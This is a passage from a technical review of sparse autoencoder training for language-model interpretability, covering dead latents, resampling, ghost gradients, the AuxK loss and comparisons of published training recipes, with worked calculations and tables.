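| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 | 99.9% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 | 36% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 49 | 9% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 125 | 12% |

The weakest penalties left the fewest latents alive here, so the penalty cannot be the only cause of death. On the attention outputs of the same layer, at least 78% of latents stayed alive at every λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few patterns in such results and call the death of latents unpredictable. Bricken and colleagues list other influences: a learning rate that is too high, a batch that is too small, too many training steps, the choice of optimizer, and repetitive data, such as too many tokens from each context.

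### The ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues plotted each latent's firing rate and often found two groups. In one autoencoder, the firing rates peaked at around 1 token in 100,000 for one group and around 1 in 10 million for the other. Almost all the latents they looked at in the more active group were interpretable, but almost none in the less active group were. They named the less active group the ultralow-density cluster and suspected that it came from SAE training, not from the language model. In very wide autoencoders, most latents ended up in this cluster.

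Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the work on another one-layer language model. His SAE had no dead latents, but about 60% of its latents fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000. These latents had nearly identical encoder rows, and 97.5% of the rows had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of these latents fired at once. But their decoder columns had no direction in common. A second SAE trained with a different random seed had almost the same shared encoder direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two. When Nanda forced the weights to stay perpendicular to that direction, a new cluster formed along a different one.

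In February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan traced the shared direction to the side effect of b_pre described earlier, in which weakly active neurons give the encoder a steady input that acts as an extra negative bias. Almost every latent has weight on these neurons, but the rare latents have almost no weight on anything else.

This can happen because each time a useless latent fires, training subtracts a multiple of x − b_pre from its encoder row. Over many firings, the parts of x − b_pre that vary from token to token partly cancel, while the steady part adds up. Adam strengthens this effect. If 100 neurons each have a steady input of 0.3, one step of size η on b_enc lowers the pre-activation by η, while the same step on each of the 100 weights lowers it by 30η.

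This explains most of what Nanda saw. The steady input depends on the language model and b_pre, so it is nearly the same for every latent and every seed. Latents with the same encoder row fire on the same unusual inputs. Nothing aligns the decoder columns, so they still look random.

Another researcher guessed that such latents are on their way to dying. Consistent with this, Bricken and colleagues found that longer training killed more of the cluster. But in Nanda's run, rare latents fired more often from about 1.6 billion tokens onwards, rising from below 1 token in 100,000 to between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 10,000. He was giving the rarest latents new weights every 120 million tokens, so his run doesn't show what they would have done if left alone.

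### Resampling step by step

Resampling gives a dead latent new weights that point at something the SAE reconstructs badly. Bricken and colleagues used this procedure:

1. **Find the dead latents.** After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, list every latent that hasn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. **Measure the loss.** Run the current SAE on a random set of 819,200 activations and record its loss on each.
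3. **Weight the activations.** Give each one a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. **Reset the decoder column.** For each dead latent, draw an activation using these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and use it as the new column.
5. **Reset the encoder.** Use the same activation as the new encoder row, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' rows. Set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
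6. **Reset Adam.** Clear Adam's stored state for every weight and bias that changed.

Squaring the loss concentrates the draws on the highest losses. Activations with losses of 1, 2 and 10 get probabilities of about 1%, 4% and 95%. This makes resampling sensitive to tokens with unusually long activations. For the same relative error, the squared error grows with the square of an activation's length, so the probability grows with the fourth power. If a start-of-text token has an activation 30 times as long as the others, resampling is 810,000 times as likely to pick it as any one of them.

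The short encoder row limits the disruption. Suppose the live rows have an average length of 1, the centred activation extends 10 units along the new direction, and the SAE already reconstructs 6 of them. A new latent with a row of length 0.2 adds 2, which cuts the error along that direction from 4 to 2. With a row of length 1, it would add 10 and overshoot, raising the error to 6. Even with short rows, five new latents that start from similar activations would add 10 in total and overshoot by the same amount. This may partly explain the sudden loss spikes that Bricken and colleagues saw after resampling.

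A bias of zero also raises L0. If a new latent's pre-activations are spread evenly around zero, it fires weakly on about half of all tokens. Reviving 10,000 latents would then add about 5,000 to L0 until the penalty makes them fire less often.

Clearing Adam's averages may change little by itself, because both have already decayed almost to zero once a latent has gone 12,500 steps without firing. Adam's bias correction, which compensates for averages that start at zero, doesn't prevent oversized steps either. Common implementations keep one step count for the whole weight matrix, so the correction has worn off by step 25,000. A revived latent therefore takes the same oversized first step as any latent that fires after a long silence, and with a steady gradient its tenth step is more than 6 times the learning rate. This supports cutting the learning rate after each resampling and warming it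 up again.

The schedule covers only the first tenth of a million-step run. A latent that dies after step 100,000 gets no new weights.

### The evidence for resampling

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the more active, mostly interpretable group. It did better than either leaving dead latents alone or giving them ordinary random weights, but they published no figures for either comparison.

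Arthur Conmy's early experiments on a one-layer model support this. He compared a version of this procedure with plain random reinitialization on several SAEs with 131,000 latents. Random weights lowered L0 slightly but also lowered loss recovered a lot. In almost all his runs, loss recovered rose sharply at each resampling. L0 also jumped, then quickly settled a little above its earlier level. Nanda had also used random weights, and he suspected this might explain why his ultralow-density cluster was much larger than the one in Anthropic's main autoencoder, where the cluster held about 7% of latents.

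Google DeepMind's interpretability team still used resampling by default in April 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues followed the steps above for their Gated SAEs and baselines, and added a learning-rate warmup after each resampling. So many latents still died in early runs on the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B that they cut their baseline SAEs there from 131,072 latents to 32,768.

They also found that resampling made hyperparameter sweeps difficult, because it raised both L0 and loss recovered. A researcher who compares two values of λ shortly after resampling measures these temporary increases along with the effect of λ. Resampling generally stopped producing gains after just over a billion tokens, far fewer than the 8 billion Bricken and colleagues used.

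### What replaced it, and who still uses it

In January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton reported that the share of dead latents grows with the size of the SAE, and that very large SAEs could easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling. They proposed replacing resampling with ghost gradients, an extra loss term for dead latents. Other changes soon made both methods unnecessary for some groups. By April 2024, Conerly and colleagues had seen no improvement in loss from either resampling or ghost gradients under their new recipe. Gao and colleagues relied on tied initialization and the AuxK loss, and Anthropic's January 2025 recipe used a calibrated encoder bias and the pre-activation loss.

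*Aligned Training* objects more generally that resampling adds settings to tune and interrupts gradient descent. It proposes constraining the weights to prevent latents from dying. About 20% of latents were dead in its standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents.

Resampling is now used mainly in small training runs, often in simplified form. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, uses it for TopK SAEs whose decoder columns have only a few nonzero entries. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) uses it for SAEs with 3,072 latents on a model of medical records. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) draws activations uniformly instead of weighting them by loss, but takes the new direction from the SAE's reconstruction error on the chosen activation.

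| Recipe | What counts as dead | Where the new direction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | No firing in 12,500 steps | Activation drawn by squared loss |
| Mendoza-Smith | Fewer than 5 firings in 1,000 steps | Largest error in the current batch |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* | No firing in 1,000 steps | Highest-loss activations in the current batch |
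| *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* | No firing on the counter | Error on a uniformly drawn activation |

The error contains only what the live latents fail to reconstruct, so a new latent that starts from it is less likely to duplicate them than one that starts from the activation itself. Some of the error may be noise, though.

Mendoza-Smith's rule could create duplicates in a different way. As written, it gives every dead latent the same activation, the one with the largest error in the batch. In an Expander SAE the copies still differ, because each column keeps only the entries its own fixed mask allows. An ordinary SAE has no mask, so latents revived at the same time would start with identical weights. The ordinary SAEs in the paper's comparisons use the same rule.

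The timing of resampling matters too. Mendoza-Smith resamples every 1,000 steps in a run of 5,000, while the learning rate falls along a cosine curve. A latent reset at step 4,000 starts with a learning rate about an eighth of the peak and has only 1,000 steps left to learn. The method skips resampling when more than 80% of latents are dead, which prevents one batch from rewriting most of the SAE.

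### Choosing the dead threshold

A threshold has to separate dead latents from latents that track rare concepts. If a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it doesn't fire on any of N independent tokens is about e^(−pN). The table gives the chance that a latent counts as dead under the rules of Mendoza-Smith (1,000 batches of 256), Jermyn and Templeton, Gao and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues.

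| True firing rate | Fewer than 5 in 256,000 | None in 2 million | None in 10 million | None in 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 88% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 100% | 14% | 0.005% | about 0% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 100% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |

With the longest window, resampling almost never replaces a latent that fires on 1 token in 10 million, the rate at which the ultralow-density cluster peaked in the autoencoder described above. Such latents are useless in practice, so Bricken and colleagues prefer to count the latents in the more active group instead of the dead ones. *SynthSAEBench* found a similar problem on synthetic data, where more latents were nearly dead at an L0 of 15 than at higher L0, even with an extra loss term to revive them.

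A window that is too short, by contrast, resets latents that have learned something rare. The minimum length depends on the SAE, because the average latent fires on a fraction k/n of tokens, where n is the number of latents. With 4,096 latents and k = 64, the average latent fires about 4,000 times in 256,000 tokens, so fewer than 5 firings suggests a problem. With 16 million latents and k = 32, the average latent would fire less than once in that window, and the same rule would reset nearly every latent.

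A window stated in steps is harder to transfer, because the number of tokens it covers depends on the batch size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a latent as dead after 100 silent steps on GPT-2 and after 1,000 on Mistral. At a batch size of 4,096, those windows would be about 410,000 and 4.1 million tokens. Li instead sets the threshold at 10 million activations and counts no latent as dead until the run has used that many, so every latent first gets a full window in which to fire.

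Latents could also be chosen for resampling by criteria other than firing rate. Conerly and colleagues suggested in April 2024 that resampling low-value latents might still lower the loss, even when few are dead. Such a rule could replace ultralow-density latents without waiting long for them to stop firing, but it would need a measure of each latent's value, which they didn't specify.

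## Ghost gradients and the AuxK loss

Resampling happens only at intervals, and each round disturbs the loss. An added loss term can instead train dead latents at every step. Ghost gradients and AuxK both do this by computing a second reconstruction from only the dead latents and training it to match the error left by the live latents.

### The ghost-gradient algorithm

Jermyn and Templeton published the method in January 2024. It adds the following work to each training step:

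1. **Run the SAE as usual.** Compute the reconstruction x̂, the error e = x − x̂ and the squared error.
2. **Run the dead latents alone.** A latent counts as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. This pass replaces ReLU with an exponential, so dead latent i outputs exp(z_pre,i). Call the sum of their decoder columns, weighted by these outputs, g.
3. **Shrink the result.** Multiply g by the number s that makes it half as long as e. Backpropagation treats s as a constant.
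4. **Measure the mismatch.** Compute the squared distance between e and s·g.
5. **Match the size of the ordinary loss.** Multiply this distance by the number c that makes it equal to the ordinary squared error. Backpropagation treats c as a constant too.
6. **Add the result to the total loss.**

In formulas, with w_i for decoder column i:

```
g        = Σ exp(z_pre,i) w_i       (over dead latents only)
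s        = ‖e‖ / (2‖g‖)
L_ghost  = c ‖e − s g‖²
```

Jermyn and Templeton chose the exponential because its output is always positive and always rises with the pre-activation. A latent with a pre-activation of −5 outputs zero under ReLU and has no gradient. Under the exponential, its output and slope are both about 0.0067. Since the output can't go below zero, the latent's contribution can grow only if its pre-activation rises, which brings it closer to firing in the ordinary pass.

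The shrinking in step 3 affects whether the dead latents' pre-activations rise. If θ is the angle between g and e, the net push on them is proportional to cos θ − ½, so it is upward only when g is within 60° of e. If step 3 made g as long as e, the push would be proportional to cos θ − 1, which is never positive. Dead latents with random decoder columns start with cos θ near zero, so at first the method mostly turns those columns towards the error. A single latent can still rise early on if its column points along the part of the error that the other dead latents miss.

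Step 5 changes little. Because s·g is always half as long as e, the squared distance in step 4 is between 0.25 and 2.25 times the squared length of e, so c stays between 0.44 and 4 when computed for each token.

Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead latents, often none. With the same number of live latents, their autoencoders performed as well as or better than those trained with resampling. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute for training the autoencoder, so they must double the number of live latents to keep the compute per live latent the same, which is possible when half would otherwise die.

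### Replication on larger models

In April 2024, Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested ghost gradients on MLP neuron activations, MLP outputs and the residual stream, in models ranging from the one-layer GELU-1L to Pythia-2.8B. Ghost gradients kept latents alive and did better than training with no countermeasure against dead latents, but they typically recovered less of the language model's loss than resampling did at the same L0.

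Rajamanoharan worked out the gradient of the ghost loss and found a flaw in it. Step 3 fixes the combined length of the dead latents' output, so the fewer dead latents there are, the larger each one's share. The gradient on a latent's pre-activation grows with that share. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 latents, the error has length 1, and the dead latents all have equal outputs:

| Dead latents | Share of each, columns parallel | Share of each, columns random |
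|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

When only one latent is dead, it gets a push 10,000 times as strong as each latent gets when 10,000 are dead and their columns all point the same way. If the columns point in random directions, the factor is 100. But the push needed to revive a latent shouldn't depend on how many others are dead.

Adam removes part of the effect of this difference, since its steps hardly depend on the size of a steady gradient. A huge ghost gradient could still slow the latent's training after it revives, because Adam's running average of squared gradients would be very high and the latent's ordinary gradients would produce tiny steps until that average decayed. The ghost loss also sends a gradient to any bias that the live and dead latents share.

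The remedy is to multiply the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead. In the example, the push on a lone dead latent then shrinks by a factor of 100,000, while the push on each of 10,000 dead latents shrinks only by a factor of 10. If the columns are parallel, the two pushes become equal. The rescaled loss beat the original on every model and site and performed about as well as resampling, particularly at an L0 between 20 and 100. Also dropping the constant c made little difference, as its narrow range would suggest.

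Resampling did comparatively better on MLP neuron activations, and ghost gradients did comparatively better on MLP outputs. This surprised the team, because the outputs are an affine transformation of the neurons. They suspected they hadn't tuned the settings well enough for each location in the model. Ghost gradients could also fail when the L1 penalty was very weak, but the resulting SAEs had an L0 far too high to be useful anyway.

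Training occasionally diverged, with the rescaled loss as well as the original. The cause was latents that the code had marked as dead but that then fired strongly. A pre-activation of −1 gives an exponential of 0.37, while a pre-activation of 10 gives about 22,000. One such latent swamps all the others and takes nearly the whole update, and above about 88 the exponential overflows in 32-bit arithmetic. The team replaced exp(z_pre) with

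```
exp(min(z_pre, 0))
```

This leaves the gradient of a truly dead latent unchanged and caps the output of a latent wrongly marked as dead at 1. They saw no divergence after the change.

They estimated a lower overhead than Anthropic did. Running the decoder twice made each update 50% slower, but total training time rose by only about 25% or less because much of it was spent loading data. Turning ghost gradients off partway through training didn't particularly hurt the results, so a run might not need them throughout.

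### Bugs in the early evidence

In February 2024, Conerly and colleagues reported a bug in Anthropic's implementation. For the first K steps of training, the code marked every latent as dead, so the ghost loss applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse.

DeepMind's explanation is that when all latents count as dead, the dead fraction is 1, so the original and rescaled losses are the same. The bug therefore spread the ghost output over the whole SAE during those steps and kept the push on any one latent small. Rajamanoharan tested this by deliberately treating all latents as dead for up to 100,000 steps, or about 410 million tokens. The original loss improved steadily as this period grew, while the rescaled loss hardly changed. Treating live latents as dead also made divergence more common, since live latents often have large positive pre-activations.

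Conerly and colleagues also became less confident in the method. Ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger models.

Another bug affected one of the first public sets of SAEs, the 12 that Joseph Bloom released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Each had about 25,000 latents. All the latents were alive in layers 6 to 11, and 80% to 86% were alive in layers 0 to 3. Each SAE took about 3 hours to train on 300 million tokens, while his earlier SAEs, which had 50,000 latents and used three rounds of resampling, took 20 hours on a billion tokens. He listed ghost gradients first among the changes responsible for the improvement.

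His code, however, computed exp(ReLU(z_pre)). For any negative pre-activation, this is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. No gradient reached the encoder row or bias of a dead latent, so the loss could rotate its decoder column but could not bring the latent closer to firing. A reader pointed out the error soon after publication. Bloom then ran ablations and concluded that the later layers had few dead latents because he had halved the number of latents at the same time. He had also added a learning-rate warmup and initialized the decoder bias at the geometric median. A correct implementation did reduce the number of dead latents further.

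In March 2024, Conerly and colleagues withdrew their advice on both β1 and ghost gradients, which no longer meaningfully improved the loss of a better-trained SAE. Their April recipe left ghost gradients out. This doesn't contradict the finding that the method revives latents in a recipe that kills many of them.

### The AuxK loss

Gao and colleagues kept the idea of training dead latents on the error but simplified the rest. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, is

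```
e      = x − x̂
ê      = W_dec z_aux
L      = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²,     α = 1/32
```

The vector z_aux holds the values of the k_aux dead latents with the largest pre-activations on that token, and zeros elsewhere. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" usually sets k_aux to 512. In effect, the dead latents form a second, less sparse TopK SAE that predicts the reconstruction error e from x.

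| | Ghost gradients | AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| A latent counts as dead after | 2 million silent tokens | 10 million silent tokens |
| Dead latents used per token | All | Up to 512 |
| Activation function | Exponential | ReLU |
| Output scaled to | Half the length of the error | Not scaled |
| Weight in the total loss | Equal to the squared error | 1/32 |
| Extra compute | 50% to 100% | About 10% |

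AuxK takes less compute than ghost gradients. It reuses the pre-activations from the ordinary encoder pass, which is the largest part of the computation, and then decodes only 512 latents per token. Ghost gradients use an exponential activation, which makes every dead latent active, so they have to decode all of them, and the compute they need grows with the number of dead latents.

Selecting only 512 dead latents per token still reaches many of them when the batch is large. If 90% of 2 million latents are dead, a batch of 131,072 tokens gives about 67 million selections, or around 36 per dead latent. A batch of 4,096 would give about one. But the selections aren't spread evenly, and a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient even when the loss selects it.

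Gao and colleagues set k_aux to a power of two close to d/2. Training was not very sensitive to k_aux or α. The insensitivity to α makes sense because a dead latent gets its gradient only from this term, and Adam largely cancels a constant factor. The main loss is normalized by one constant computed at the start, but they normalize the auxiliary loss separately for each token because the size of the error changes during training. They occasionally saw NaNs at large scale and don't identify the cause, though dividing by the error of an almost perfect reconstruction could produce them.

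### How well AuxK works

Gao and colleagues report that AuxK removed almost all dead latents by the end of training, although they attribute the reduction in their GPT-2 small ablation mostly to AuxK and tied initialization together. AuxK does nothing until a latent has been inactive for 10 million tokens, or 76 steps at their batch size, which is consistent with the early spike in dead latents in those runs.

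About 1.2 million latents, or 7%, were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE. They didn't have the compute to train it to convergence, so a longer run might have revived more. For comparison, they cite Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive by the same 10-million-token threshold. That SAE was twice as large and used a different language model and recipe, so we can't attribute the whole difference to AuxK.

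Later experiments compare runs with and without the loss more directly. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini for medical search. The table gives dead latents averaged over three seeds, where a latent is dead if it fires on none of the training documents or queries:

| k | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) |
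| 128 | 1,296 (14%) | 184 (2%) |
| 256 | 374 (4%) | Not run |

The reduction is far larger than the variation between seeds, but the difference between 38 and 184 is not, since their 95% intervals are ±116 and ±153. In the table, raising k also reduces dead latents without any extra loss term, but it makes the SAE less sparse.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that an auxiliary loss on dead latents stopped their number from growing during training. The loss also improved accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on the paper's own test, which uses words with several meanings. The paper calls this loss Ghost Grad, but it selects the top dead latents as AuxK does, so results on "ghost gradients" from different papers may refer to different losses.

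Leaving the loss out can leave most latents dead on larger language models. Naihin and Stambler turned it off in 50-million-token runs on Qwen3-8B, and 61% of latents were dead at layer 9, 83% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. Their main runs, with the loss on, had almost none. Those runs used ten times as many tokens, so some of the difference may come from training length.

They write that every major public recipe they know of includes this loss or an equivalent, but *Llama Scope* and Anthropic's April 2024 recipe use neither.

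### Dead latents that AuxK leaves behind

AuxK can't revive many of the latents that die when the outlier severity γ is high. In the worst cases that Simon and colleagues tested, at least 75% of latents stayed dead even with AuxK.

AuxK also works less well on very sparse SAEs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained TopK SAEs with AuxK on a weather-forecasting network and counted a latent as dead if it hadn't activated for 5 million inputs. Dead latents took much longer to disappear in SAEs with a lower k, especially those with many latents. In the sparsest SAEs, adding latents had no measurable effect on the validation loss, perhaps because the extra latents stayed dead.

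A low k makes it harder for AuxK to revive dead latents. AuxK trains them without requiring them to be in the ordinary top k, but a latent revives only when it enters that top k. If pre-activations are roughly normal across 8,192 latents, the cut-off for entry is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean at k = 64 and 2.9 at k = 16.

The nearly dead latents that *SynthSAEBench* found at an L0 of 15 fit this pattern. *SynthSAEBench* interprets them as a sign that training had settled into a poor local minimum. The problem was worse for Matryoshka SAEs than for BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs otherwise gave the best latents on the benchmark, and their lower quality at a low L0 seems to come from dead latents rather than a flaw in the architecture.

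### Changing the target

Part of the trouble with Matryoshka SAEs is that standard AuxK trains every dead latent on the error of the full SAE. The benchmark's SAEs have nested groups of the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. A dead latent among the first 128 should instead be trained on the error of that group alone, which is much larger. If the first 128 latents leave 60% of the variance unexplained and all 4,096 leave 25%, the standard loss trains the dead latent only on the 25%, which leaves out most of its group's error.

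*SynthSAEBench* therefore computes a separate loss for each group size m:

```
L_aux,m = min(D_m / k_aux, 1) · ‖(x − x̂_m) − ê_m‖²
```

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. D_m is the number of dead latents among those this group adds to the previous one, and ê_m is the reconstruction from up to k_aux of those dead latents. This produced better SAEs with fewer dead latents, especially at a low L0, but some dead latents remained.

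The first factor weakens the loss when few latents are dead, as DeepMind's correction did for ghost gradients. It may also limit the loss for the smallest group. The benchmark sets k_aux to d/2, or 384, for its BatchTopK SAEs. With the same value here, the factor for the first 128 latents would be at most one third, even if all of them were dead.

Li uses a different rule for eight runs trained side by side. It divides the total number of dead latents by 8 times the smaller of 256 and the largest number of dead latents in any one run, then caps the result at 1. If only one latent is dead across all eight runs, the factor is 1/8, compared with 1/384 under the benchmark's rule. Adam should cancel much of this difference for the dead latent itself. The factor matters more for b_pre, which also gets a gradient from the ordinary loss and affects every latent.

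Several versions also freeze the error so that no gradient flows back through it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* and *SynthSAEBench* both do this. Otherwise, the auxiliary loss would also train the live latents to leave an error that the dead latents can reconstruct more easily.

In a transcoder that covers many layers, each layer has its own error. *Cross-Layer TopK* ranks the dead latents of all layers together and keeps the K with the highest scores, so a layer with many high-scoring dead latents can take more of the K places. It trains the selected latents on the sum of the layers' squared errors, using the same decoders as the main reconstruction.

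### Changing the activation function

The ReLU in AuxK gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which trains SAEs on vision-language models, replaced it because many of its inactive latents had negative pre-activations. Using the raw pre-activations was unstable, since large negative values passed through the decoder and overshot the error. The paper also considered softplus, a smooth function that is always positive, before settling on a leaky rectifier, which leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones.

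The leaky rectifier produces a gradient, but it doesn't always help. If a dead latent's output is negative, the decoder update turns its column away from the error, because a negative multiple of a column pointing that way reduces the error. Once the column points away, the encoder update lowers the pre-activation further. The exponential in ghost gradients avoids this because its output is never negative.

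The instability of raw values may also affect other recipes. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* passes the selected pre-activations to the decoder without a ReLU. These values are usually positive when there are more dead latents than the loss can select. When there are fewer, the loss uses all of them, including any with large negative pre-activations.

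### Other ways to keep latents alive

AuxK does nothing for a latent that fires just often enough to avoid being counted as dead. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds a similar loss, aux_zipf_loss, for latents that are underused but not yet dead. It could help with the nearly dead latents in *SynthSAEBench* and the ultralow-density cluster, as long as it doesn't push latents for truly rare concepts towards more common ones.

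Since January 2025, Conerly and colleagues have used the pre-activation loss instead, which reaches latents with negative pre-activations but doesn't point them at the error. Changing the encoder can also help. Naihin and Stambler ran their cosine-based encoder without an auxiliary loss and compared it with the ordinary encoder:

| Qwen3-8B layer | Dead, ordinary encoder | Dead, cosine encoder |
|---|---|---|
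| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |

The cosine encoder in the table learns a separate exponent for each latent, and it also explained more variance than the ordinary encoder at every layer. A version with one exponent for the whole SAE did about as well at layers 9 and 27 but left 85.3% of latents dead at layer 18, slightly more than the ordinary encoder. The per-latent version still left more than a quarter of latents dead at every layer, so it reduces the need for an auxiliary loss but does not replace one.

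## Comparing whole recipes

Most researchers start from a complete published recipe and change a few settings. The table compares six. The newest is the TopK recipe from *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), which was used on the small language model Pythia-70M. A dash marks a missing value or a setting that doesn't apply.

| | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Conerly and colleagues, April 2024 | Conerly and colleagues, January 2025 | Gao and colleagues, 2024 | McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Lim and colleagues, 2026 |
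|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | JumpReLU | TopK |
| Sparsity | L1 | L1 × column length, λ = 5 | tanh, λ = 20 | k | Target L0 | k = 64, 128 or 256 |
| λ ramp | – | First 5% | Whole run | – | 50,000 steps | – |
| Activation length | – | √d | √d | 1, per token | 1 | – |
| Encoder start | – | Decoder transpose | Transpose × d/n | Parallel to decoder | Decoder transpose | Decoder transpose |
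| Bias start | b_pre at median | Zero | b_enc from data | b_pre at median | Zero | – |
| Decoder columns | Length 1 | Free | Free | Length 1 | Length 1 | Length 1 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Falls as 1/√n | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Rate schedule | – | Decay, last 20% | Decay, last 20% | Constant | 1,000-step warmup | – |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 | 131,072 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
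| Gradient clipping | – | 1 | 1 | On GPT-4 only | – | – |
| Dead latents | Resampling | No method | Pre-activation loss | AuxK, weight 1/32 | – | AuxK, weight 1/32 |

In Anthropic's three recipes, whether a remedy for dead latents is worth having seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. By April 2024, Conerly and colleagues had under 1% dead latents without resampling or ghost gradients. Several of the other changes in the table could explain this, but the team published no runs that test them separately. In January 2025, Conerly and colleagues again included a loss term against dead latents.

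The OpenAI recipe has changed less. Lim and colleagues still use its tied initialization, unit-norm decoder columns and AuxK settings. Google's approach has also spread. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts JumpReLU and an L0 penalty for SAEs on Qwen3-Instruct models, partly because of Gemma Scope's results. Google has since added a Matryoshka loss in its Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

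Copying a recipe doesn't guarantee the same result at a different sparsity. Lim and colleagues kept everything fixed except k and trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on 1 billion tokens. They counted a latent as live if it fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens:

| k | Live latents | Average firing rate of a live latent |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 0.8% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 15% |

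The last column is k divided by the number of live latents. At k = 256, a small group of latents fires very often and the rest hardly fire, even though AuxK was on. By contrast, raising k reduced the number of dead latents in the attention-output SAEs of Wang and colleagues. The learning rate of 10⁻³ may be too high for k = 256, or k may be too large for d = 512, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

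### Why one-at-a-time ablations mislead

In 2023 Arthur Conmy ranked five parts of SAE training by their effect on L0 and loss recovered, using a one-layer language model. He called the ranking a list of guesses. Most of his runs used 245 million tokens, about 3% as many as Bricken and colleagues used.

| Conmy's rank | Part of the recipe | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of latents | More latents still lower the loss, but some benchmark scores get worse |
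| 2 | Resampling | Anthropic dropped it by April 2024 |
| 3 | Learning-rate warmup, repeated after resampling | Google kept the initial warmup, while OpenAI trained without one |
| 4 | Learning rate | OpenAI and Anthropic now adjust it to the size of the SAE or run |
| 5 | Shuffling | Nearly everyone shuffles, still without a clean test |

Resampling probably ranked so high because the rest of the recipe killed many latents. The repeated warmups were useful because of resampling, since a revived latent takes oversized Adam steps. Once a recipe keeps latents alive by other means, resampling and the repeated warmups lose most of their value.

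Suppose a researcher measures the share of dead latents with and without resampling, and with and without a gradual rise in λ. These numbers are invented:

| | λ at full strength from the start | λ raised gradually |
|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 60% | 3% |
| Resampling | 20% | 2% |

Starting from the recipe with neither resampling nor the ramp, adding resampling removes 40 percentage points of dead latents and adding the ramp removes 57. These reductions sum to 97 points, although only 60% of latents were dead. Starting from the recipe with both, dropping resampling increases dead latents by only 1 point, so resampling looks useless. All four runs are needed to see that the two changes mostly solve the same problem. Testing five such choices this way would take 32 combinations, or 96 runs with three seeds each, before any learning-rate tuning.

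Comparing finished SAEs has the same difficulty, because they usually differ in several ways at once. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measures how much intervening on single latents damages a language model. Across different models, TopK latents caused more damage than JumpReLU latents. But when both SAEs came from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and had 18,000 latents, JumpReLU latents caused more damage (p = 0.036). The difference between two JumpReLU SAEs with different recipes was much clearer, with a median damage of 0.51 for Gemma Scope and 2.06 for a community SAE on a log₂ scale. The paper suggests that Gemma Scope's unit-length decoder columns may be one reason.

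### Why a lower loss can mislead

Researchers also need a way to measure which recipe is better. Conerly and colleagues looked for changes that lowered the total loss, but acknowledged that a low loss isn't their ultimate goal. Losses at different values of λ also can't be compared, so Anthropic chooses λ based on how useful the resulting latents are for interpretability.

L0 is easier to interpret but less stable, because it counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. This may be why Conerly and colleagues once saw L0 fall by 30% while the squared error and L1 penalty barely changed. Suppose 70 latents each have a value of 0.2 and another 30 each have a value of 0.004. If the 30 weak latents drop to zero, the L1 sum falls from 14.12 to 14, or 0.8%, while L0 falls by 30%.

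Such a shift can look like a major improvement on a plot of error against L0. In the one-layer SAEs of Conerly and colleagues, halving L0 from about 39 to 20 roughly doubled the normalized MSE, from 0.066 to 0.131. On that curve, lowering L0 by 30% would normally raise the error by about 45%. A run with 30% lower L0 and the same error would therefore look much better, although its training loss had hardly changed.

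### Choosing L0

An SAE can also reach a better point on that plot with worse latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE whose L0 is too low reduces its error by mixing concepts. A small calculation shows how much this can reduce the error.

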